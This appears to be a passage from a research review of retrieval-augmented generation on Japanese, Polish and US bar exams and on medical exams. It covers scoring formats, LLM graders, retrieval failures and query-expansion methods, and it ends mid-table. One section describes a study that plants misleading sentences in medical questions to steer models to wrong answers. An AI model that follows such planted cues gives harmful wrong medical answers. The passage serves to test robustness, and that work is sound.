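*JBE-QA* (Cao, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) split the Japanese bar exams from 2015 to 2024 into 3,464 true-or-false items, on which GPT-4.1 achieved an F1 score of 0.724. F1 combines the share of statements the model called true that were true with the share of all true statements it identified. *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (Shin, 2026) tested the same model on the 2024 exam in its original form. The model answered 40% of the questions correctly and earned 67 of 175 points, below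 the pass mark of 93.

These results are less contradictory than they look. If a question has three statements and the judgments are independent, a model that judges 74% of the statements correctly will get about 40% of the questions completely right. F1 also differs from accuracy. About 48% of the items are true, so a program that always answered "true" would have an accuracy of about 48% but an F1 of 0.645. The exam years differ too, and Cao and colleagues left out 52 questions that they couldn't split.

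The official scoring rule lies between the two formats because it gives some partial credit. In a group of three or more answers, a candidate loses two points for one mistake and gets zero for the group after a second. For a group of five answers worth four points, raising the accuracy of each answer from 80% to 90% raises the expected score from 53% to 75% of the points, if mistakes are independent. If only a perfect group earned points, the expected score would rise from 33% to 59%.

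The joint format tests more than legal knowledge. Shin trained one version of GPT-4.1 on 2,770 separate statements and another on fewer than 500 whole questions. The first scored 64 points on the 2024 exam, slightly less than the untrained model. The second averaged 92.3, so practice with the format added about 25 points without any documents. When the second version also checked its own answers, its average rose to 94.7, just above the pass mark.

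Shin's prompt may have made the joint format harder than necessary. GPT-4.1 had to give only the answer, so it judged several statements in one short string of digits without writing out any reasoning. Output rules can also distort results in the split format. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an F1 score of only 0.055 because it usually added an explanation, and the script then counted its answer as "false". With four worked examples in the prompt, its score was 0.751. If retrieved passages changed a model's output style in the same way, a retrieval experiment could show a large gain even if the model's legal judgments were no better.

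Neither of these teams tested retrieval, but the XLaw-JP-27B experiments tested it in both formats. Retrieval added 14.7 points on separate statements about the Civil Code, and 19 and 12 percentage points on two complete bar exams. The subjects and search methods differed, but there is no sign here that joint questions regularly gain twice as much.

### From a knowledge test to a written judgment

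In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates answer 50 single-answer questions, usually with three options, then write a judgment in a fictional case. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish open model with 11 billion parameters.

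For the knowledge test, the researchers compared closed-book answers with two kinds of retrieval. A basic search supplied ten provisions from statutes and regulations, and they ran it with and without the answer options in the query. A more complex system rewrote the question and also searched the Chamber's decisions and a legal commentary. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Exam | Model | Closed-book | Basic | Basic, with options | Elaborate |
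|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier years | GPT-4.1 | 77.9 | 80.7 | 80.7 | 88.4 |
| Earlier years | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.5 | 68.7 | 67.5 | 85.1 |
| Earlier years | Bielik | 65.9 | 68.3 | 67.1 | 77.4 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 72.0 | 78.0 | 84.0 | 74.0 |
| 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.0 | 62.0 | 54.0 | 66.6 |
| 2025 | Bielik | 64.0 | 72.0 | 78.0 | 70.0 |

On the 249 questions from earlier years, the elaborate system added between 10.5 and 15.6 points. These are large gains for single-answer questions with only three options. But Karp and colleagues had developed the system on those same questions, and on the new exam it added only two points for GPT-4.1 and six for Bielik. (Claude ran out of time after 30 questions. The 66.6% is its accuracy on those, and its official score was 40%.)

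Two of the models did better on the new exam with the basic search than with the elaborate one. According to the examiners, the questions were mainly about statutes, so the added court decisions may have been a distraction. But the exam had only 50 questions, so even GPT-4.1's 12-point gain is a difference of six questions.

Part of the gain on the earlier exams may also have come from extra reasoning. In the closed-book test, GPT-4.1 and Claude could produce at most ten tokens, while the elaborate system called the model many times per question.

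Karp and colleagues describe the knowledge scores as satisfactory, though the examiners had expected more than 90%. The models did much worse on the written part, where a pass required 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors. The official examiners gave 37 points to GPT-4.1, 30 to Claude and 8 to Bielik, and said that fundamental errors would have disqualified all three.

All three models used the elaborate retrieval system to write their judgments, while human candidates had only their own knowledge. No model also attempted the judgments without retrieval, so the exam shows that retrieval wasn't enough to pass, but not whether it raised or lowered the written scores. Every model received zero out of 30 for its use of legal provisions, the category where access to the law might seem most useful. The judgments cited provisions that don't exist and applied real ones to the wrong issues.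 GPT-4.1 supported its reasoning with earlier decisions that had little to do with the case.

There was only one case, and the examiners knew that AI had written the judgments. They said this didn't affect their marks because the texts were so different from human candidates' work.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to grade the same judgments using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave 88 points to GPT-4.1, 90 to Claude and 85 to Bielik. For legal provisions, where the examiners had given no points, it gave each model 28 out of 30.

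Using GPT-4o as the grader could easily hide a benefit from retrieval. The examiners scored GPT-4.1 and Bielik 29 points apart, while GPT-4o scored them three points apart. If GPT-4o compressed other differences as much, a real improvement of ten points would appear as about one. Its scores could also show a benefit that doesn't exist, because it might rate a judgment highly for its official-looking citations without checking whether they apply. The examiners found that GPT-4.1's text looked professional until they read it closely.

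### What word overlap measures

Researchers often grade written answers automatically by comparing their words with those of a reference answer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues mainly used ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the series has *m* words, the answer has *a* words and the reference has *r* words, the score is

2*m* / (*a* + *r*)

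Suppose the reference answer is "Do not take ibuprofen with warfarin." The dangerous answer "Take ibuprofen with warfarin" shares four words with it in the same order and scores 2 × 4 / (4 + 6), or 80%. The correct answer "Avoid combining warfarin and ibuprofen" shares two words, but they are in reverse order, so only one counts and the answer scores 18%.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also ran the five models and four corpora from their multiple-choice tests on seven sets of open-ended medical questions. Most came from patients and other members of the public, so they aren't exam questions. These are the average ROUGE-L scores, in percent.

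| Model | Closed-book | PubMed | Textbooks | Yahoo Answers | HealthCareMagic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 13.6 | 14.4 | 13.8 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.9 | 13.6 | 13.3 | 13.2 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.1 | 14.2 | 13.2 | 12.8 | 12.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.2 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 14.2 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.6 | 13.9 | 13.9 | 13.9 | 13.7 |

On the written-answer questions, 16 of the 20 scores with retrieval are higher than the closed-book score before rounding, whereas on the multiple-choice exams 18 of 20 fell. This suggests that written answers benefit more, but the largest gain is only 1.2 points, and the table may favor retrieval. Each of its scores with retrieval is higher than all four retrievers' scores for the same model and corpus in a separate breakdown, which would happen if the table used the best retriever for each set of questions. In the breakdown, 50 of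 the 80 combinations of model, corpus and retriever beat the closed-book score, but just 8 of the 32 with the two Llama models did.

Much of the benefit also comes from a single set of 80 BioASQ questions that experts wrote from PubMed literature. With PubMed as the corpus, Llama-3.1-70B's score on these questions rose from 21.9 to 29.0, while its average on the other six sets fell by about 0.7 points. The right abstract contains both the facts and wording that may resemble the reference answer, so retrieval could raise the score even if the closed-book answer was just as correct.

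A change in answer style can affect the score more than retrieval does. In a smaller test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 14.3 with one worked example in the prompt and 17.2 with three. This difference is more than twice the largest average gain from retrieval. The examples may have shown the model how the reference answers were written.

MeQSum, one of the seven sets, also seems a poor test of answering questions. It was designed for summarizing patients' questions, which may explain why the models scored only 5 to 7 on it.

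Word overlap scores can also hide a gain. A model that replaces a wrong dose with the right one changes a single word, so its score barely changes. A model that uses a passage to give a fuller answer than the reference may lose points for length. The small differences in the table therefore don't show that retrieval left the medical quality of the answers unchanged. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't directly measure whether the evidence supports the answers.

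### Which answer does a model prefer?

Li and Zhu had GPT-4 compare pairs of responses to health questions instead of using reference answers. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 each answered with and without retrieval. For each pair of systems, GPT-4 judged at least 80 comparisons on each of four qualities. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, with every system starting at 1,000.

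| Quality | GPT-4o, closed-book | GPT-4o, retrieval | GPT-3.5, closed-book | GPT-3.5, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 932 | 1,271 | 812 | 986 |
| Readability | 1,180 | 1,082 | 873 | 865 |
| Knowledge | 1,062 | 696 | 1,346 | 896 |
| Reasoning | 991 | 1,259 | 774 | 976 |

GPT-4o's answers with retrieval scored 339 Elo points higher for usefulness than its closed-book answers. Under the usual Elo formula, they should win about 88% of matches against the closed-book answers. On the multiple-choice exams in the same study, retrieval changed GPT-4o's accuracy by less than three percentage points.

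These findings are compatible because a preference doesn't measure how much better an answer is. Retrieval could win most comparisons by making every answer slightly more detailed, without correcting a single error. Li and Zhu suggest that answers with retrieval were less readable because they were more formal.

Li and Zhu write that retrieval improved knowledge, but their figures show that knowledge ratings fell by 366 points for GPT-4o and 450 for GPT-3.5 when retrieval was added. The ratings also put GPT-3.5 without retrieval first, well ahead of the stronger GPT-4o. The order of the four systems is exactly the reverse of their order for usefulness, so the researchers may have swapped winners and losers by mistake. Retrieved passages could also have lowered the ratings by adding irrelevant information, which the criterion penalizes, but that wouldn't explain why GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4o when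 neither used retrieval. Until someone resolves the contradiction, these ratings can't show whether retrieval improved or reduced knowledge.

The ratings have no confidence intervals, and one match can move a rating by up to 40 points. The eight-point difference in GPT-3.5's readability is therefore too small to interpret, though the differences in usefulness and reasoning are much larger.

### Written answers about a German guideline

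The German cancer guideline experiment by Vollmer and colleagues gives stronger evidence that retrieval can improve written answers. Each model answered the same 50 questions with and without passages from the guideline. Claude Sonnet 5, which was not being tested, compared each response with a reference answer. It rated accuracy from 1 to 5 and recorded whether the response contained a false or invented claim. It was not told which responses had used retrieval.

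| Model | Change in accuracy rating | False claims, closed-book | False claims, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | +0.94 | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | +0.86 | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.72 | 58% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.36 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | +0.30 | 28% | 4% |

On average, the accuracy rating rose by 0.64 points, and the share of responses with a false claim fell from 42% to 4%. The rating gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were not statistically significant, perhaps partly because both models were already near the top of the scale. On 25 more questions from the same guideline, the average gain was 1.11 points.

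Three specialists also rated the answers and found almost the same gain, 0.61 points. The researchers had removed citations to hide which answers had used the guideline, but the specialists guessed correctly 98.5% of the time when asked. Expecting those answers to be better could have influenced their ratings. Vollmer and colleagues point out that the specialists and the model grader could both favor the same recognizable features, so their agreement doesn't rule out bias.

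Retrieval shortened the average answer from 484 words to 264, so a preference for long answers can't explain the gain, which was still 0.48 points after adjusting for length. Shorter answers have fewer chances to contain a mistake, but if false claims occurred at a constant rate per word, the shorter length alone would have reduced the share of responses with false claims from 42% to only about 26%.

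Changes in human grading can be as large as the effect under study. The specialists gave a commercial system with access to the guideline an average accuracy of 3.80 in an earlier round and 4.78 in the later one. In the earlier round, they also found false claims in only 1.3% of Mistral's closed-book answers, while Claude later recorded 36%. If the rate was only 1.3%, retrieval could have lowered it by at most 1.3 percentage points. The specialists' later ratings agreed much more closely with Claude's on how common false claims were overall.

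These gains are probably an upper estimate, because the questions came from the guideline itself and the search worked unusually well, with a recall of 92% for the first five passages.

The earlier round is one more reason to doubt that simple questions benefit least. On easy questions, the commercial system with the guideline scored 4.46, while the models without retrieval scored between 2.42 and 2.81. On hard questions, it scored 3.54 and the others between 2.54 and 2.98. This comparison mixes different models, and the blinding had probably failed here too, so the exact differences are unreliable. But the pattern resembles the one in the Chinese exam, where knowledge questions gained more than case questions. A question about how strongly the guideline recommends a treatment, for example, can be easy with the guideline open but hard from memory.

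## Why can a model fail with the right documents available?

A model can get a question wrong even when the corpus contains the answer. The search may miss the passage with the answer. If the search finds it, the model may still rely on other passages, or it may misapply the right one, for example by overlooking an exception. In a detailed review by medical experts, the search missed more than half of the facts a good answer needed. The models' citations then left out between a quarter and nearly half of the facts the search had found.

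### Telling the failures apart

Comparing a model's scores with retrieved and gold passages separates search failures from other failures. To distinguish failures of selection from failures of application, researchers can take the questions the model got wrong even though the search found the gold passage, and ask them again with only that passage. A correct answer then suggests that the model had failed to select the gold passage, while a wrong answer suggests that it can't apply the passage even without distractions. Answers can change by chance, so totals over a whole exam are more informative than the result for one question. GPT-4o-mini, for example, got more than a third of the US bar questions wrong with the gold passage in its prompt.

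*Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026), a benchmark of Bangladeshi law, includes a task that tests whether a model can select the right law from the text it is given. The model receives the correct section of a statute along with four other sections, so a wrong answer can't be due to a failed search.

Butler and Butler (2026) sorted errors by a fixed rule in *Legal RAG Bench*, a set of 100 questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia. They based each question on one passage from a judges' handbook, which they had split into 4,876 passages. They counted an answer that the retrieved passages didn't support as a hallucination, even if it was correct. They counted a supported but wrong answer as a retrieval error if the passage the question was based on was missing from the results, and as a reasoning error if it was there.

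The rule doesn't separate errors of selection from errors of application. It also understates how many errors come from the search, because it counts a model as hallucinating when the model fills a gap in the results from memory. GPT-5.2's answers went beyond the passages on 3% of the questions with the best retriever, and on 13% and 18% with the other two.

The best retriever gave the models the labeled passage for 86% of the questions, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 93% and 95% correctly. The other two retrievers supplied it for about half of the questions, and the models answered 73% to 77% correctly. Changing the retriever therefore affected accuracy far more than changing the model. With each of the weaker retrievers, both models still answered at least 20 questions correctly without the labeled passage. They may have used other passages or knowledge from training, and only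 a closed-book test could show which. Butler and Butler founded the company that makes the best retriever, and GPT-5.2 graded the answers, including its own.

### An expert review of 800 medical answers

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, traced evidence from the search to the finished answer. They tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both released in 2024, on 200 questions, half from patients and half from practice material for the US licensing exam. Each model answered every question with and without 16 passages retrieved from research abstracts, textbooks, clinical articles, guidelines and Wikipedia. Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 judgments about the questions and the 800 answers.

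The researchers checked the passages and answers against 1,924 required facts, which were single statements that an adequate answer had to include. For the patients' questions, physicians had already marked these facts in the reference answers. For the exam questions, GPT-4o selected them from expert explanations, and it agreed with a medical student on 81% of a sample. Nine medical students compared every passage with every required fact. Nine residents and fellows judged the answers without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval.

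The largest loss occurred in the search. Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages supported any required fact, even partly, and for 31% of the questions none of the 16 passages did. Together, the passages covered 40.7% of the required facts (an earlier version of the paper put this at about 33%). The corpus had more than 50 million entries, so it probably contained many of the missing facts. Coverage was 53.6% for patients' questions but only 27.8% for exam questions. The long case histories in exam questions can lead the search to irrelevant passages, as the stories in bar questions do.

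Both models listed their references, so the experts could see which passages each model had chosen. In the table, selection precision is the share of cited passages that were relevant, and selection recall is the share of relevant passages that the model cited.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection precision | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Selection recall | 48.5% | 27.4% |
| Required facts covered by cited passages | 30.6% | 22.1% |
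| Answers without a false statement, closed-book → retrieval | 68.0% → 62.0% | 39.5% → 38.5% |
| Change in share of statements that were true | −1.6 points | −1.9 points |
| Change in share of answers with every required fact | −2.5 points | −2.0 points |
| Change in share of required facts stated | −0.3 points | −5.3 points |
| Accuracy on 308 exam questions, closed-book → retrieval | 71.1% → 70.5% | 49.4% → 45.8% |

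More than half of the passages the models cited were irrelevant, though their precision was still about twice the roughly 22% expected from citing passages at random. About a third of Llama's references were to sources the search hadn't returned, and the researchers couldn't find 77% of the ones they checked in a sample. Citations are an imperfect measure of which passages a model used, though, because it can use a passage without citing it or add a citation to information from its training.

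Most of the losses in answer quality are small. GPT-4o's six-point fall is 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately on which statements were true (0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4o got two fewer exam questions right, and Llama got 11 fewer. Retrieving 16 passages improved none of the measures, but these results don't establish that retrieval generally does harm.

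Kim and colleagues also compared how often the models stated a required fact with and without retrieval, grouping the facts by what had happened to the evidence for them. Partly stated facts count as half in the percentages below.

| Evidence for the fact | GPT-4o, closed-book | GPT-4o, retrieval | Llama, closed-book | Llama, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found and cited | 63.7 | 66.8 | 51.9 | 57.1 |
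| Found but not cited | 63.2 | 58.8 | 52.0 | 50.7 |
| Not found | 58.1 | 56.4 | 46.7 | 39.4 |

Comparing cited with uncited evidence is partly circular, because a model that states a fact is more likely to cite a passage for it. The figures for evidence that the search didn't find are more informative, since they don't depend on what the model cited. Llama stated 46.7% of these facts without any passages, but only 39.4% when given 16 passages that didn't contain them. The passages seem to have kept it from stating some facts it could otherwise recall. Shorter answers could explain some of the drop, since retrieval cut answer length by almost half in the German guideline experiment.

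The models also made more errors when they cited irrelevant passages. Llama's statements were true 94.0% of the time when it cited a relevant passage and 85.3% of the time when it cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%.

### Sufficient passages, with and without noise

To try to rule out search failures, Nourbakhsh and colleagues selected 100 PubMedQA questions for which all four of their retrievers had returned enough information to answer, according to a language model judge. In a second test, they mixed in 20 unrelated documents. The table shows percent accuracy with two of the retrievers.

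| Model | Closed-book | BM25 | BM25 with noise | MedCPT | MedCPT with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41 | 58 | 30 | 44 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41 | 66 | 26 | 54 | 34 |
| Mistral-7B | 46 | 51 | 31 | 39 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41 | 38 | 31 | 36 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38 | 35 | 25 | 36 | 28 |

With sufficient passages from BM25, Llama-3.1-70B gained 25 points, while Qwen2.5-72B didn't improve with any retriever. With the unrelated documents added, Llama-3.1-70B fell to 26%, and every model did worse than closed-book. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that the main bottleneck is how models use evidence, but acknowledge they didn't measure this directly.

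The results are probably too extreme to be accurate. With 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of about ten points. If the judge was too generous, some of the apparent reading failures were search failures. Qwen2.5-72B's 35% is also hard to believe for a model with the answer in its prompt, since older models gained about 30 points from retrieval on PubMedQA in MIRAGE.

Most of the scores with noise are below the 33% that guessing would give. The extra documents may have made the models answer "maybe" too often or reply in a form that the scoring didn't recognize. Prompt length alone is unlikely to be the cause for Llama-3.1-70B, which did best with 25 or more retrieved documents in a separate test on exam questions.

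These are also research questions, each with a source abstract that contains the answer. A sufficient passage is harder to define for a licensing question.

### Are doctors' explanations a fair ceiling?

*MedExpQA* (Alonso, Oronoz and Agerri, 2024) used explanations by volunteer doctors as gold passages for questions from the Spanish exam that admits physicians to specialist training. The test set has 125 questions in Spanish, with English, French and Italian translations. The table shows Mistral 7B's accuracy in English after training on other questions from the same exam.

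| Text supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 68.0% |
| 7 retrieved passages | 69.6% |
| Up to 32 retrieved passages | 75.2% |
| Doctors' explanation of the wrong options only | 81.6% |
| Full explanation with give-away phrases hidden | 88.0% |
| Full explanation | 94.4% |

The best retrieval result captured 7.2 of the 26.4 points that the full explanation added, or 27%. This was a favorable case. On average across four trained models and four languages, retrieval lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 55.4% with seven passages and 54.4% with up to 32. Retrieval did more for models without this training, but few of the gains were statistically significant. (The paper gives the number as five of 64 comparisons in one place and three in another.)

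A model's accuracy when given the full explanation is not a fair upper limit for retrieval, because the explanation often contains the answer. One doctor wrote "This option is false" about the option the candidate had to identify as false. Another, a psychiatry resident, gave no medical reasons and remarked on the time saved by "marking the fourth one directly". A model given that explanation could answer correctly without any medical knowledge.

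Alonso and colleagues had GPT-4 hide such phrases, but the explanations still contain much of the reasoning needed to answer. In the paper's example, the question describes a man with skin lesions and blood in his urine and asks which of five statements about his disease is false. The redacted explanation still labels the first two statements "True" and gives the fact that contradicts the third, which is the answer. It also names the man's disease, which a model given only a textbook description of the disease would have to work out from his symptoms.

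Even the redacted explanations test whether a model can follow a worked solution. A fairer ceiling would use passages that state the general medical facts and leave the model to apply them. The gold passages for the past bar exams were closer to this, since they stated only the legal rule. Because the medical ceiling is too high, the 27% figure understates the share of useful information that retrieval supplied. That share is 36% with the redacted explanations as the ceiling.

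### How a passage displaces a remembered answer

A language model calculates the probability of each answer from the whole prompt, using what it learned in training. It doesn't first recall an answer and then check it against the passages. Any text that makes a wrong option more likely can therefore lead the model to choose that option, even if it learned the right answer in training.

A passage that favors a wrong option can change a model's answer if the right option has only a small lead, but not if the lead is large enough. In a simple model of this effect, the margin *m* is the natural logarithm of the right option's probability divided by that of its strongest rival. The passage reduces the margin by some amount *d*, and the answer becomes wrong if *d* is greater than *m*. Suppose *d* is 1. If the right option starts at 60% and the rival at 40%, the margin is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41,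 and the passage changes the split to 36% and 64%. If the split starts at 95% and 5%, the margin is about 2.94, and the right option still has 87% afterward.

In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) added a medically irrelevant sentence to each MedQA question to suggest a particular wrong option. The correct answer to one question is smudge cells, a type of damaged white blood cell. Adding that the patient's aunt has a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers made Llama-3.1-8B change its answer to teardrop cells. Across nine open models, the added sentences lowered accuracy by 19 to 32 points.

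The models still had the medical knowledge. In a test of four models, average accuracy was 40.8% when a sentence added to the prompt pointed to a wrong option and 78.5% when it pointed to the right one. The researchers then left the sentence in place but blocked the models' attention to it (attention is the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text). Accuracy was about 65% in both cases, close to the score on the original questions.

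Reasoning didn't solve the problem, as two reasoning models among the nine lost about 20 points each. When prompted to think step by step, Llama-3.1-8B labeled the parrot a red herring but still used it as a clue.

These losses are an upper estimate for retrieval, because the sentences were in the question rather than in a retrieved passage, and Hong and colleagues chose the ones that most misled another model. Milder sentences from an earlier benchmark lowered the same nine models' scores by 7 to 13 points.

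*The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from retrieval itself, though on general-knowledge questions. When none of the five passages in the prompt contained the answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39.8% of trivia questions correctly. After the researchers trained it on 800 questions from a different set, with passages that included misleading ones, its score rose to 68.9%. Such brief training can't have taught it the answers to so many unrelated questions, so it must have already known many of those answers but failed to use that knowledge when it had unhelpful passages.

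### Why near misses do more harm than irrelevant text

Amiraz and colleagues also measured how misleading a passage is. They told a model to answer from a passage and to decline if the passage didn't contain the answer. For a passage that doesn't contain it, the distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

distracting effect = 1 − P(model declines | question, passage)

They then gave seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters a gold passage and one distracting passage. Weak distractors (effect below 0.2) lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, and strong ones (above 0.8) lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points. *The Power of Noise* (2024) had earlier reported that accuracy fell by up to about a quarter when models received the gold document along with one related document that didn't contain the answer.

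Search engines tend to return strong distractors, which are irrelevant passages that look like answers. Distractors near the top of the results misled models more than those lower down, and reranking made the top ones even more misleading. If a passage looks enough like an answer for the search engine to retrieve it, it will often look like one to the model too.

When Amiraz and colleagues had a language model write distractor passages, those that were merely on the same topic as the question were the least misleading. Passages that suggested a specific wrong answer were much more misleading, even if they cast doubt on that answer. For example, one question asks which film features the song "On the Road Again", and the passage with the correct answer names *Honeysuckle Rose*. A distractor calls it a misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Given both passages,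 the small model Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

This would explain why a sentence about a parrot can mislead a model while a whole page on an unrelated subject may have no effect. *MUDDLE* (2026) cites earlier work in which some off-topic documents even helped. The large losses from 20 unrelated documents on PubMedQA don't fit this pattern, but those scores are doubtful for other reasons.

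In law and medicine, a passage on a related topic usually suggests an answer even when it doesn't apply to the question. A court decision on defamation may state that truth is a defense, which is correct for defamation but wrong for Pauline's privacy claim. Exam writers often make wrong options plausible by using a related rule or a similar disease, so a good corpus will contain passages that seem to support those options.

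The reason a rule doesn't apply may also lie outside the passage, in a later decision or another state's law. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of Bankruptcy Rule 8002, which sets the deadline for bankruptcy appeals. A model that has only this rule might conclude that a court has no jurisdiction over a late appeal. The rule is accurate and on topic, but jurisdiction depends on the governing statute and on appeals court decisions.

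Even recent models often fail to distinguish similar statutes. In *Which Changes Matter?* (2026), GPT-5.2 had to identify the applicable statutes within groups of easily confused ones. When at least one statute in a group applied, it chose exactly the right ones 58.6% of the time. Adding worked examples to the prompt made it miss fewer applicable statutes but choose more inapplicable ones. The test didn't include obviously irrelevant statutes for comparison, so the direct evidence that near misses do more harm still comes from general-knowledge questions.

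A similar but wrong source can come from the model's memory as well as from the corpus. In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, closed-book models confidently cited Indian statutes where the Bangladeshi equivalents applied. In such a case, even when retrieval supplies the right passage, the model has to use it instead of the answer it learned in training.

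## Which changes to retrieval recover the missing gain?

The best-supported change is to have the model reason about a question first, then search with that reasoning instead of the question alone. On sets of medical exams, this has raised average scores by about 2 to 6 points over closed-book answers for several models from 2023 and 2024, while plain retrieval added little or lowered the score. Filtering out irrelevant passages sometimes adds a little more. Other methods add worked examples or choose when to search, but their largest published gains shrink when they are tested with an independent corpus or against a consistent baseline. Most of these methods also use much more computation than a single closed-book answer, and researchers have rarely tested closed-book models with the same amount of computation.

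### Searching for the legal issue instead of the story

Bar exam questions make poor search queries because their stories share few words with the legal rules needed to answer them. To address this, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 each question, asked it to identify the key legal issue and state the applicable rule, and added its response to the search query.

In the question about Pauline, who sues a newspaper over an article about her birth, GPT-3.5 listed four kinds of invasion of privacy and chose "public disclosure of private facts". The gold passage concerns this claim, but the question does not use the phrase. GPT-3.5 also made a mistake about truth as a defense, but the mistake does less harm in a search query than in the prompt for the final answer, because search depends mainly on the right vocabulary.

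The table shows the percentage of bar questions for which BM25 and one of the dense retrievers each returned the gold passage in the first ten results.

| Text used for the search | BM25 | Dense (E5-large) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 5.03 | 7.00 |
| Paraphrase of the question | 5.03 | 6.11 |
| Question and step-by-step answer | 9.65 | 12.77 |
| Question and legal issue with rule | 11.31 | 15.86 |

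Having GPT-3.5 add the issue and rule more than doubled recall for both retrievers. Paraphrasing didn't help, so the benefit must come from the added legal content. The search still missed most gold passages, especially for the past exams, where BM25's recall rose only from 0.75% to 3.10%. The largest dense retriever gained little or nothing.

Accuracy rose much less than recall, in relative terms. Llama 3 8B scored 37.8% closed-book, 41.1% with BM25 and the plain question, and 44.4% with BM25 and the expanded query. The expansion therefore added 3.3 points to plain retrieval, and the whole system gained 6.6 points over closed-book. (In both retrieval conditions, the model tried ten passages one at a time, and the researchers kept its most confident answer.)

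One reason for the modest gain is that a gold passage often doesn't lead to a correct answer. It raises Llama's accuracy by only 19.5 points on average. The expansion found the gold passage for another 6.3% of the questions, so the expected gain is

0.063 × 19.5 ≈ 1.2 points

The actual gain was larger, probably because the expanded queries also found unlabeled passages that state the same rule.

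On the housing questions, better recall didn't improve accuracy. Expanding the query raised BM25's recall in the first ten results from 40.8% to 51.1%, but Llama's accuracy with the top passage fell from 68.2% to 67.4%. Llama saw only that passage, and the expansion raised the share of questions with a gold statute in first place by just four percentage points. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini only with expanded queries, so we can't tell from its scores how much the expansion contributed.

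### Asking follow-up questions

A single search can also fail because the right query depends on a fact the model has not yet found. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine with Iterative Follow-up Questions* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a system called i-MedRAG. The model first writes one or more queries about the exam question. For each query, the system retrieves passages and the model writes a short answer from them. The model then writes new queries based on the earlier queries and answers. After a fixed number of rounds, it answers the exam question using all the queries and answers collected.

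One MedQA question describes a man with bladder cancer who has ringing in his ears a week after chemotherapy. The test-taker must work out which drug is responsible and choose how it works against the cancer. With plain retrieval, GPT-3.5 found nothing useful and didn't choose an option. With i-MedRAG, its first query, about how the chemotherapy drug for this cancer works, again found nothing. The second query was about side effects, and the third, about which of the drugs can cause hearing loss, returned cisplatin. The fourth, about how cisplatin works, led to the correct option, cross-linking of DNA.

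These are the accuracies in percent.

| Model | Exam | Closed-book | Plain retrieval | i-MedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | MedQA | 65.0 | 66.6 | 69.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Medical MMLU | 72.9 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MedQA | 64.7 | 66.5 | 73.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Medical MMLU | 77.2 | 78.1 | 78.4 |

On MedQA, i-MedRAG scored 3.1 points higher than plain retrieval with GPT-3.5 and 7.1 points higher with Llama. Its gains over closed-book answering were 4.6 and 8.9 points. (The paper reports relative improvements, so Llama's 8.9 points appear there as 13.7%. The 75.0% score for Llama in the paper's text doesn't match its table.) On medical MMLU, where most questions are simpler, i-MedRAG's follow-up questions added only 0.4 points to plain retrieval. More rounds of follow-up questions tended to help on MedQA, but on MMLU the scores leveled off or fell after one or two.

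The best numbers of rounds and queries differed between models and exams, so Xiong and colleagues chose these numbers using 100 separate validation questions. A hospital would need a similar set of questions with known answers to tune the system for its own use.

### Reasoning first and searching once

A less compute-intensive approach is to have the model reason about the question once and use all of its reasoning as the query. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *RAR²*, asked Qwen2.5-7B to "reason step by step to identify the relevant knowledge that may be involved". They searched with this text using BM25, and the model answered the question with the first 32 passages in its prompt.

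They also trained a version of the model for this task, using 10,000 questions from MedQA's training set. For each question, they sampled 15 chains of reasoning and counted a chain as good only if it led to the correct answer both directly and through the passages it retrieved. They also sampled answers written with retrieved passages and sorted them by whether they were correct. The training made the good chains and answers more likely and the bad ones less likely.

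The table compares both versions with i-MedRAG and plain retrieval, which Xu and colleagues ran on the same base model. MedBullets has practice questions for the US licensing exam, MedXpertQA has very hard medical questions, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions, of which the study used 105. Scores are in percent.

| Test | Closed-book | Plain retrieval | i-MedRAG | RAR², untrained | RAR², trained |
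|---|---|---|---|---|---|
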